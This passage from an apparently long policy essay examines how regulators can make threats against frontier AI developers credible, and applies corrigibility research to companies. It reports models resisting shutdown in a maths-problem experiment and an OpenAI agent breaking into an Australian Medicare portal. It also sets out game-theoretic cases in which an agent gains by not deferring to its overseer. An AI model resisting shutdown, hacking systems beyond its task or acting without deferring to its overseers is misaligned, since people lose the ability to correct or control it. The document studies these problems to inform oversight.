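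| Length of refusal | Maximum fine | Daily penalties at the product rate | EU revenue lost if the Commission bars the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | €600 million | €82 million | €329 million |
| 180 days | €600 million | €493 million | €2 billion |
| One year | €600 million | €1 billion | €4 billion |

The European Commission does not clearly have the power to impose daily penalties in cases about models. Its procedural rules mention "periodic penalty payments" for models, but only when setting time limits for imposing and collecting penalties, and they give no rate. The Commission might avoid this problem by investigating the developer's chatbot, since *Article 75c* allows daily penalties when a company refuses an inspection of a product or ignores an order to correct it. But a court might object if the Commission used an inquiry into a chatbot mainly to get access to the model's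 weights. Amending Article 101 to add this power would be simpler.

### How small penalties make a ban believable

Barring a popular model also hurts its users, and developers know this. Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which he set out with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, addresses this problem. The regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through civil and criminal penalties to the loss of a licence only while the company refuses to cooperate. It moves back down once the company starts cooperating.

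An example shows why the lower steps matter. Suppose barring a model would cost European users €2 billion. Its developer has refused access, and the Commission sees a 5% chance that the developer is hiding a danger that would cause €10 billion of harm. The expected harm is €500 million, so barring the model isn't worth the cost. The developer can make the same calculation, so it keeps refusing access.

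Now suppose the Commission can impose a fine first. Every developer with a dangerous secret pays it and keeps refusing, but only one in eight of the others does, because the rest were stalling or guarding trade secrets and decide refusing isn't worth the fine. Among developers that still refuse, the chance of a dangerous secret is now about 30%. The expected harm is about €3 billion, so the bar is worth imposing. Without a smaller penalty, a regulator can't tell which refusals are serious and may never impose the bar. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought the public would accept a harsh penalty more readily after gentler ones had failed.

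The EU has most of the enforcement steps for AI models, from informal talks to withdrawal. It has also added a mild step at the bottom, in which developers that sign its voluntary code of practice can expect more trust and those that don't can expect more requests for information, as Christoph notes. The EU lacks daily penalties, which would come near the top, between a single fine and a ban.

American retaliation could deter the EU from using some of the steps it does have. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. If the Commission expected tariffs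 to do €2 billion of damage on top of the €2 billion cost to users, the bar in the example would no longer be worthwhile. Retaliation against ordinary fines would do even more harm, because the Commission would lose its cheap way of finding out who is merely stalling.

So far the Commission hasn't backed down. It sent its first formal questions to AI companies a month after Trump's warning, and Google changed how it displays search results in September, according to etailment. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Officially, it has only sent questions and is assessing the answers. Developers will learn much more about its willingness to intervene from the first large fine than from these questions.

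### Acting before the next model

If the Commission opens those investigations in December, about five months will have passed since the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched new models since then. A finding about the models involved may therefore come too late to protect anyone from them, though it could still deter the next violation.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, suggests what to expect with AI developers. Its main duties applied to the largest platforms from August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the platforms nevertheless began to take the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing findings. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

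Frontier developers have more reason than social networks to stall, because a few months' lead over competitors may be worth more to them than the eventual fine. The Commission could respond with its emergency power to keep a model off the market, but that requires initial evidence of a breach, which a developer that refuses access is withholding. The Commission could treat the refusal as the breach, since refusing access is itself an offence. It would still have to show an urgent risk of serious damage.

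The US government has the opposite problem. Since the June order, developers can believe that it will act quickly, but they don't know what would prompt it to intervene, so the threat is a poor guide to how they should behave.

### Supervising developers like banks

Bank regulators avoid some of these delays by supervising the largest banks continuously. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. The banks send them reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and the supervisors can ask for almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. They mostly examine how a bank manages its risks, and look into the details when something seems wrong.

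Continuous supervision would suit frontier AI. A developer can't schedule its riskiest work around an annual visit if supervisors are there all year, and a team that knows the company will notice when an answer doesn't match what it has seen. The number of companies is also manageable. At the Federal Reserve's staffing rate, six developers would need 90 to 120 supervisors, about three times as many people as the Commission's unit has now. This would cost a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a frontier model, and regulators could charge the developers for it, as they often charge banks.

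Supervisors with full access to a company may still fail to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. People who work alongside a company for years can come to share its view of what is reasonable, and some will hope to work there. Continuous supervision therefore helps most with detection and speed, but may make a regulator less willing to punish. Rotating the staff would help, though each new team would have to learn the company again.

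### Approval before release

A mandatory audit before release, much like the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, makes the threat credible in a different way, because the regulator only has to withhold approval rather than take a product off the market. The developer then forgoes revenue every day until it cooperates, and no official has to impose a penalty or defend one in court. If a new model would earn €10 million a day, a developer that kept auditors out for 60 days would forgo €600 million, as much as the maximum EU fine in the earlier example.

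This works only if the approval process is rigorous. An understaffed agency would fall behind on reviewing models, and companies and customers would press it to approve them without proper checks. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that if developers could choose among private auditors with no government standards, the auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

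Continuous supervision would also cover training and internal use, which an audit before release does not. It would work well alongside an approval requirement, which would give the developer a strong reason to answer the supervisors' questions.

### Has the threat of legislation moved developers?

Developers may also change their conduct to head off new laws. Their record on voluntary promises gives some idea of how strong this effect is.

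In July 2023, seven companies made commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect their weights from theft. Nine others joined later. The Biden administration presented the commitments as a step towards binding rules. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies in a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

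These scores reflect the companies' public disclosures. A company might guard its weights well and sensibly say little about how, so a zero doesn't prove a broken promise. But outsiders couldn't check whether the company had kept its promise, and a company risks little by neglecting a commitment that nobody can check. Congress hadn't passed the binding rules either, so any pressure the companies felt in 2023 had probably faded.

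Anthropic's pause commitment was more specific. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful competitors. The argument has some force, but it applies to almost any unilateral promise that puts a company at a disadvantage. A law that bound every developer would remove this excuse, but the possibility of one does not, because until it passes a careful company still accepts that disadvantage alone.

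The promises of September 2026 were made under much greater pressure. Models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and midterm elections were approaching. In a poll cited in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to make safety standards and independent audits mandatory, arguing in a letter (ARI, 2026) that companies can limit voluntary access as they choose.

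Shortly before that letter, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and the White House Accord followed two weeks after it. Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it states that turning its recommendations into law may make sense later. Signing it was an easy decision for companies that wanted to avoid stricter laws.

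Other motives could have produced the same promises:

- The incidents had damaged the companies' reputations, and customers who give AI agents access to their systems want to know that somebody is checking them.
- Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and investors dislike the prospect of a model that breaks into other companies.
- Some executives believe what they say about the risks. Amodei's pledge that month to slow the development of the most advanced AI drew a public rebuke from Trump, so he can hardly have made it to please the White House.
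- OpenAI's offer of "employee-like access" followed a similar one from Anthropic, and it may simply not have wanted to look less careful than its main competitor.

OpenAI later offered its evaluators access on terms well short of what Altman had promised, even though the bills were still before Congress in November. If the threat of legislation had been its main motive, it would have had good reason to be more generous. The weaker terms seem to fit concern for reputation better, because the promise made headlines and the terms took weeks to emerge. But OpenAI may not have expected the bills to pass, or may have needed time to arrange access safely.

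A company that takes the threat of legislation seriously can also try to write the law. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a dangerous model, and the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft would also override several state AI laws and let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sees the draft as an attempt by a company targeted by a capricious government to protect itself.

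After the June order, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But a government that must win a case before it can act will often act too late. An emergency order that expires without a judge's approval would protect developers with less risk to the public. Anthropic's bill would have made the threat of intervention less credible for every developer, although lobbying for it was not resistance. After safety advocates attacked the draft, the company's head of federal affairs said its language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

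## Does corrigibility apply to companies?

The threat of intervention works only on a developer that thinks it would be penalized for resisting. AI safety researchers want a stronger guarantee from AI systems, called corrigibility, which means accepting correction even when the system could get away with refusing. A company also pursues goals, knows more than its overseers and would often earn more if they left it alone. Research on AI systems may therefore help explain what a rule against resistance can and can't achieve with companies.

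### Four conditions

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible AI system. The table translates each into a duty for a developer.

| A corrigible AI system | A corrigible developer | Nearest legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off | Gives evaluators access and carries out lawful orders | Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act |
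| Does not manipulate or deceive its programmers | Answers truthfully and does not prepare a model for the test | The AI Act's fines for misleading answers |
| Repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them | Fixes or reports a failed monitor or off switch, even if nobody else has noticed | Incident reporting, which covers only serious incidents |
| Stays correctable as it changes and builds new systems | Keeps each new model, agent and subsidiary within the overseer's reach | The Kill Switch bill's duty to maintain an off switch |

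The last two conditions go well beyond a ban on resistance. A developer can stay silent about a broken monitoring system without refusing any request, and one that moves its riskiest training to a subsidiary in a country without inspections may still obey every order it receives. The second condition is also stricter than most law, because a company can mislead its regulator into issuing convenient orders and then obey them all.

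### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would not disable its own off switch. Their robot is designed to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average:

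0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A perfect overseer would allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Deferring is then worth 6:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains by deferring because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know. Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

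This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer to anyone who makes mistakes less often than it does. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it should defer only to an overseer who is wrong less than 5% of the time, and if it is certain, only to one who is never wrong.

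Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

### Why a company might not defer

Some companies will see their regulator as the toddler. Engineers who have worked on a model for a year may be 95% sure that it is safe, and they may doubt that evaluators with three weeks can judge it better. They could be badly overconfident, but they will still decide whether to defer based on what they believe.

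When an agent is confident, even a small rate of error in oversight can make deferring the worse choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that is 90% sure its client will like an expensive hotel. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5, so the assistant should book without asking if it would mishear more than about 1% of answers.

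A company may also profit while others bear the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot has no interests that conflict with the human's, which is rarely true of a company and its regulator. Suppose a developer gains the full 10 from a good action but bears only 1 of the 10 in harm that a bad one causes. Acting at once is now worth 5.6 to the developer and deferring is worth 6 − 6.4e, so it will defer only if the overseer errs less than about 6% of the time.

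If the harmful action earns the developer a profit of 3, acting is worth 7.2, and the developer won't defer even to a perfect overseer. A guaranteed fine of more than 3 for the harmful action would change that. Fines and liability therefore do for a company what designers do for the robot when they give it the right goal, but only to the extent that the company expects to pay.

Finally, a company may distrust the overseer. After the June order against Fable 5, a developer might well estimate that the government is wrong in more than 40% of such cases. A regulator with more expertise would make fewer mistakes, which would give developers a reason to defer even without penalties.

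Even when the user has perfect judgment, an AI assistant can do better by sometimes acting without asking if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. New code crashes an old system, while old code on a new system just fails to delete the files. Always asking before running the code gives an average payoff of 1. Running old code without asking, and asking only about new code, gives 1.75.

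A developer similarly knows its model, while a government may have secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse it. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, which is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access. But they also found cases in which telling the human a little more made the assistant defer less, so slightly better access won't necessarily make a developer more willing to accept the regulator's decisions.

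### Thornley's theorems

In the off-switch game, the robot wants to help the human. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents with almost any goal and proves three theorems about them. In plain terms:

1. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent that prefers shutdown will try to bring it about.
2. An agent with enough preferences to be useful will often care whether someone presses the button.
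3. An agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes make sacrifices now to control the button later, and a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

Thornley illustrates the third theorem with an agent that collects facts. It might give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown and collect 101 tomorrow. A developer might likewise accept a year of lower profits to move its data centres beyond a regulator's reach.

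Several of the theorems' assumptions fit a company fairly well. Thornley's agents plan ahead, rank outcomes consistently and can compare any two of them. Companies also plan, and money gives them a common scale for comparing very different outcomes. They are often patient too, since investors value a company largely for its future profits. But companies may not rank outcomes consistently, because directors disagree and majority votes can produce cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

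The first theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. A company that cared only about profit would fit this assumption, but one whose staff thought it wrong to deceive an inspector, whatever the company gained, would not. This is the assumption that a company's culture is most likely to make false.

Thornley doubts that training an AI system to dislike interfering would be enough. The system might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or a bigger temptation than any in training might outweigh its dislike. Companies have the same two problems. Employees who have learned not to delete emails may make phone calls instead, which leave no written record. A company that was honest when it risked a small fine may not be when an inspection could bankrupt it.

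In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent's preferences can change when somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the harm it might do has a reason to comply.

This reply works for a company that cares about the harm and believes the overseer. It also suggests that orders should explain the danger. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details. If so, the company could learn little from the order except that the government was serious.

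### Deterred or corrigible?

A deterred company yields to oversight because resisting would do it more harm than good, while a corrigible company lets oversight proceed even when resisting would do it no harm. The two behave alike while the overseer is watching, but a deterred company may resist when it thinks nobody will find out.

For example, suppose evaluators have asked for every test of a model's hacking ability. After they leave, an engineer finds another set of results on an old server, and they are bad. Handing them over would delay the launch and cost $20 million. The penalty for withholding them is $100 million, but the company puts the chance of discovery at 5%, so the expected penalty is only $5 million. A company that complies only to avoid penalties would therefore withhold the results, while a corrigible company would send them without doing the calculation.

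Soares and colleagues warned against relying on penalties to control AI systems. If a system loses points for deception but would still gain by misleading its programmers, it has a reason to look for tricks that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to giving a toaster that burns bread a cooling element to compete with its heating coil. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

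Legislators have less choice, because they can't redesign a company's motives from scratch. If a company already has reasons to resist oversight, rules that counteract them may be worth having. But the warning helps explain why companies keep finding ways to obstruct oversight that the rules don't mention.

Another approach is to remove the motive for resisting. Soares and colleagues studied an AI system that is compensated for whatever it would lose by being shut down. A government could similarly pay a developer its lost profits when it orders a model taken offline. The developer would then have little reason to resist the order, but two flaws in the AI version would probably apply to companies too.

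The first is that a fully compensated system won't use any resources to keep its off switch working as it builds new systems. The second is that it may want a shutdown when things go badly. In one example, the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, so that it is compensated as if the coin had landed heads. If a government based compensation on the profits of models that stayed on the market, a developer with a failing model might welcome a shutdown order too.

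### Charters, boards and employees

A company has no single mind that could be willing to accept correction. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) describes how nineteenth-century courts had the same difficulty when they tried to apply criminal intent to corporations. The law's solutions included strict liability, which does not require proof of intent, and a doctrine that treats employees' combined knowledge as the company's. Similarly, a company could count as corrigible if nobody in it would carry out an executive's order to cover something up.

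A company could start by ranking cooperation with oversight above profit in its charter. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an AI system with a similar ranking. The system puts deference, a working off switch, honesty and caution above its ordinary task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure on any of those.

Existing charters are weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A large enough profit can still outweigh the other two. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they stand to gain from the profit.

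The ordinary duties of directors come closer to a ranking. Delaware forbids directors to knowingly have a company break the law, even if that would be profitable. They must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, over a listeria outbreak that killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board could ask for a regular report on every request from an overseer and every refusal. But a ban on breaking the law does little where oversight is voluntary, as in OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo.

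Executives' pay also matters. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a machine-learning paper, proposes rewarding an AI system's actions by how well they would have served its goal if it had rejected all changes to that goal. The system then gains nothing by actually rejecting them. In simple navigation puzzles and coding tasks, such systems accepted shutdowns and new goals while still performing well. A company could similarly base executives' bonuses on what a model would have earned without an intervention, so that they would lose nothing personally by switching it off. It would need a separate penalty for launching a model that a regulator had to switch off, because their bonuses would not fall in that case either. Shareholders would still want the model back online.

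Employees are probably the best protection, because a cover-up usually needs several of them. If ten people know about one and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If legal protection for whistleblowers doubles each person's chance to 20%, the chance of a report rises to 89%. In practice people are influenced by their colleagues, so a culture of silence could make the true figures much lower. If AI agents did most of the work and only three employees knew, the chance of a report would be 27%, assuming 10% each.

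Whistleblower protection works partly by deterring misconduct, since it makes discovery more likely. It also lets conscientious employees correct a company when its executives won't, whereas a single AI system has nobody inside it who can do that.

These measures can make a company more corrigible, but its owners and directors can usually undo them. A company under pressure from competitors could amend its charter, as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Legislators would be unwise to assume that any developer would accept oversight without the threat of intervention.

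### When the overseer is bad

A company that always defers could be dangerous under a corrupt government, for example one that wants AI to track its opponents. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a corrigible system can do more harm than good under a poor overseer and a beneficial system can resist correction. Nayebi's own design guarantees a benefit only if an overseer who expects the system's action to be worse than a shutdown reliably switches it off. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which argues for making corrigibility an AI system's central goal, concedes that the approach needs careful governance to prevent misuse.

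The usual reply is that corrigibility doesn't mean obeying everyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authorities, with a submissive one, which follows all instructions, even malicious ones. A company could sensibly apply this distinction by letting its overseer inspect and stop its work without agreeing to do whatever the overseer wants. Anthropic did roughly this when it refused the Pentagon's contract terms but obeyed the June order.

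A government that can only stop companies from doing things has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also tell them what to do, though it could still use shutdowns to punish critics. Orders to alter a model are harder to classify. Adding a safeguard and removing one are both corrections in a sense, and a bad government might well order a removal.

The reply also depends on who decides whether an authority is legitimate. If the developer decides, it will be tempted to call the regulator illegitimate whenever an order is expensive. An independent court is a better judge, and a developer can still be corrigible if it openly challenges an order while obeying it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares corrigibility to a constitutional constraint, under which an agent accepts that others may narrow or revoke its mandate. A constitution also limits those who hold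 that power. Where courts do what the government wants, the reply fails, and a developer may be right to resist.

Legitimate authorities can also disagree. When the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, a developer could not defer to both governments. For now, the developer's home government will usually win because it has more power over the company, which makes its orders more credible but doesn't mean they are wiser.

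### Orders that a developer can't carry out

A willing developer can obey a shutdown order only if its systems have a working off switch. If the developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Its agents may also have started programs on other companies' computers. Soares and colleagues pointed out that even defining a safe shutdown can be difficult. An AI system that controls heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it stopped at once, but taking everything apart safely could require parts of it to keep running for days.

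The model itself may resist being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

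Thorstad argues that these results provide little evidence about catastrophes, since the task was harmless and most of the trouble came from one model. That is fair, and all three models are now old. But even a small failure rate would matter in an emergency. If a developer had 10,000 copies of a model running and 2% of them avoided shutdown, 200 would still be running after the order.

The Kill Switch bill's separate duty to maintain an off switch is essential, because a penalty for defiance can't make a broken switch work. Developers should have to test the switch regularly on running systems, including any agents those systems have created.

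## What does a low number of interventions show?

Regulators should seldom have to force anything on developers who accept oversight, whether out of fear or out of principle. The number of interventions is easy to collect and to explain to voters, but a low number does not prove that a rule against resistance works, because very different situations can produce it.

### The argument for counting interventions

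The case for the frequency yardstick has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Interventions are costly. They take products away from users, use up regulators' time and sometimes hit the wrong company.
2. A threat that works makes interventions rare, because developers behave well to avoid them.
3. A rule under which interventions are rare is therefore working.

Both premises are largely true. The order against Fable 5 took a product away from hundreds of millions of people for almost three weeks. On the second premise, the CMA, Britain's competition authority, argues that a perfect system for blocking anti-competitive mergers should deter companies from proposing any, which would leave it none to block.

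A working threat leads to few interventions, but a low number still doesn't show that the threat works, because it can have other causes. Similarly, a person who never sees a doctor may be healthy or may be unable to afford one.

The argument also includes the cost of interventions but leaves out the harm they prevent. If withdrawing a model would cost $600 million and prevent $2 billion of harm, a regulator that doesn't intervene keeps its number of interventions low but leaves the public $1.4 billion worse off. A new regulator may also have to intervene a few times before developers believe its threat, so a good rule can lead to several interventions at first.

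### The argument for a busy regulator

Other people take many interventions as proof that a regulator is doing its job. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending, wanted the country's competition authorities to take on more cases. Oxera's *The future of mergers* (2018) quotes the office's finding that British authorities imposed £65 million in fines between 2012 and 2014, while German authorities imposed almost £1.4 billion.

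The German total was more than 20 times as large, which the relative sizes of the two economies can't explain. The British authorities may well have been too timid. But German companies may have fixed prices more often, or a few very large cases may have ended in those years. If either is true, the higher total doesn't show that Germany was better at preventing cartels.

An agency can also raise its number of interventions without helping anybody. An AI regulator could probably fine ten developers for late paperwork in the time it takes to investigate one dangerous model. *The Phase 2 deal mortality meter*, an analysis of British merger investigations by the law firm Linklaters, points out that companies abandon some deals and regulators block others, and that people can use this to celebrate intervention or to criticise it.

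### Why a year might be quiet

At least five explanations fit a year in which a regulator hardly ever intervenes:

- Developers obey the rules because they fear the regulator.
- The regulator knows about violations but lacks the staff or the nerve to act.
- The regulator is captured, meaning that its staff side with the industry.
- Developers hide their violations well.
- There is little to find, because the developers would have been careful anyway or because the rules ask for very little.

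Several of these explanations can be true at once. A developer might be careful with its public models because it fears intervention, and also hide problems in the models that only its staff use.

A quiet year does almost nothing to separate the explanations. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a rule works and that its regulator does nothing. If the rule works, there is a 90% chance of a year without interventions, since even careful companies sometimes slip. If the regulator does nothing, the chance is 100%. After a quiet year, the observer should put the chance that the rule works at

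0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47%

The observer started at 50%, so the quiet year is, if anything, mildly bad news.

### Influence before anyone intervenes

A power that seems unused can still affect behaviour, because people change their plans when they expect somebody powerful to object. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in the 1930s as the "rule of anticipated reactions". He cited Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, who said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to their next move, and that they hardly ever had to reverse course because they usually guessed correctly.

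Friedrich thought one visible reversal suggested that the same influence had probably shaped many other decisions. If he was right, the June order against Anthropic affects far more than the two models it covered, because American developers now have to consider how the government might react to launches that no official has mentioned.

This still doesn't make the frequency of interventions a good measure, because anticipating a reaction can do harm. Friedrich blamed fear of the public's reaction for the Foreign Office's failure to make its position clear before the First World War. Similarly, a developer might drop a safe and useful product because it expects officials to dislike it, and the number of interventions would stay low.

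If every quiet year counts as evidence of hidden influence, the claim that influence exists can never be proved wrong. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, found a way to test for such influence. In the 1970s the US Congress rarely held hearings on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and many people concluded that the agency was out of control. Weingast and Moran objected that the better Congress's threat of punishment works (its "club behind the door"), the less often Congress has to carry it out. Rare hearings were therefore consistent with both control and neglect.

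They looked instead at which cases the FTC chose to bring. Between 1964 and 1976, it brought a larger share of its cases under a consumer lending law when the senators overseeing it favored consumer activism more, as measured by a liberal group's ratings of their votes. After the 1976 election, most of those senators left the subcommittee. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 within two years, while the agency still had many activist cases under way. Hostile hearings followed in 1979. It seems that Congress intervened when the agency and its overseers had come to disagree.

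Public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the agency, so this doesn't prove that the senators controlled the agency. Researchers could use the same method to study AI developers, by checking whether developers change what they test after a regulator announces a new priority but before it issues any order.

Another method is to ask the people who see plans before companies abandon them. A 2007 survey of British competition lawyers found that companies dropped or altered about five mergers for every one that the authorities blocked or modified. According to a VoxEU column on this research, the ratio is a minimum because the survey missed deals that companies dropped without outside advice. The CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* also concludes that deterrence, though hard to measure precisely, is worth several times the direct effect of enforcement.

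Some of the abandoned mergers may have been harmless, so the survey measures how much the threat of intervention changed companies' plans, not whether the changes were beneficial. Even so, a confidential survey of AI developers' lawyers and safety staff would be cheap. Researchers could ask them how many launches they had delayed or changed because they expected a regulator to object, and what was wrong with the original plans.

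### Inspectors paid by the catch

Rewarding inspectors for what they find can destroy the deterrence that a government wants. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which every AI company must use a private, government-licensed regulator. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the paper's main example, investing costs a regulator 1 unit per company and gives it a 60% chance of detecting unsafe work. A regulator that doesn't invest detects nothing. Companies can see whether their regulator has invested, and in the cases of most interest they work safely if it has and cut corners if it hasn't.

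Suppose the government pays regulators 1.2 units for each unsafe company they catch. A good regulator loses the 1 unit it invested, because its companies behave and it catches nobody, while a bad regulator also catches nobody but has invested nothing. Regulators therefore stop investing and companies cut corners, yet the number of violations found stays at zero. Bova and colleagues warn that such regulators give "a false impression of safety".

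Their remedy, the "vigilant incentive", pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe work. The table shows a regulator's profit per company.

| Payment scheme | Good regulator, safe companies | Bad regulator, unsafe companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 unless it misses unsafe work | 0.2 | 0 |

In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whoever does best, many but not all regulators then invest. Some become careless again after companies have been safe for a while. There are far fewer frontier developers than companies in the model, and they probably plan further ahead, so the simulations are a rough guide at best.

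The remedy also depends on somebody else discovering what the regulators missed. The figures above assume that the government always does. If it discovers only a share m of the misses, a bad regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and investing is worthwhile only if

1.2 × m > 1, so m > 83%

If the government found half of them, it would have to pay more than 2 per company. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs a strong monitoring capacity of its own.

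A public agency faces the same problem if its legislature sets its budget by the number of violations it finds.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal did not hold individual patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the direct effects as minor.

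OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI itself apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At least 29 more days passed before the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first noticed the message a day and a half later.

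OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. Some checking was reasonable, and OpenAI was also reviewing other incidents. But the Australian agency confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, so OpenAI could surely have sent a warning sooner and kept checking afterwards.

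Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. So from June to September, Australian officials did not know that an AI agent had broken into one of their websites, although similar incidents elsewhere were in the news by late July. A penalty for concealment might have shortened the last 29 days of that period, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or the government could have shortened the first 54 days.

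OpenAI found the breach by looking for it and reported it without being legally required to, so it was not resisting oversight in the usual sense. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that such reports were voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring them.

The breach did not add to the number of interventions, even after it became public. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

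Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that Australia's government now plans a regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks of their models or for reporting incidents too slowly. If the regulator works, reports will probably rise in its first years, and penalties may too. Judged by the number of interventions, Australia would appear to be doing worse, although its government would know much more than it did in July 2026.

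### Evidence that separates the explanations

Some other measures should look different depending on why a year was quiet.

| Why interventions are rare | Random audits by an independent team | Incidents that outsiders discover | Conduct after the powers begin |
|---|---|---|---|
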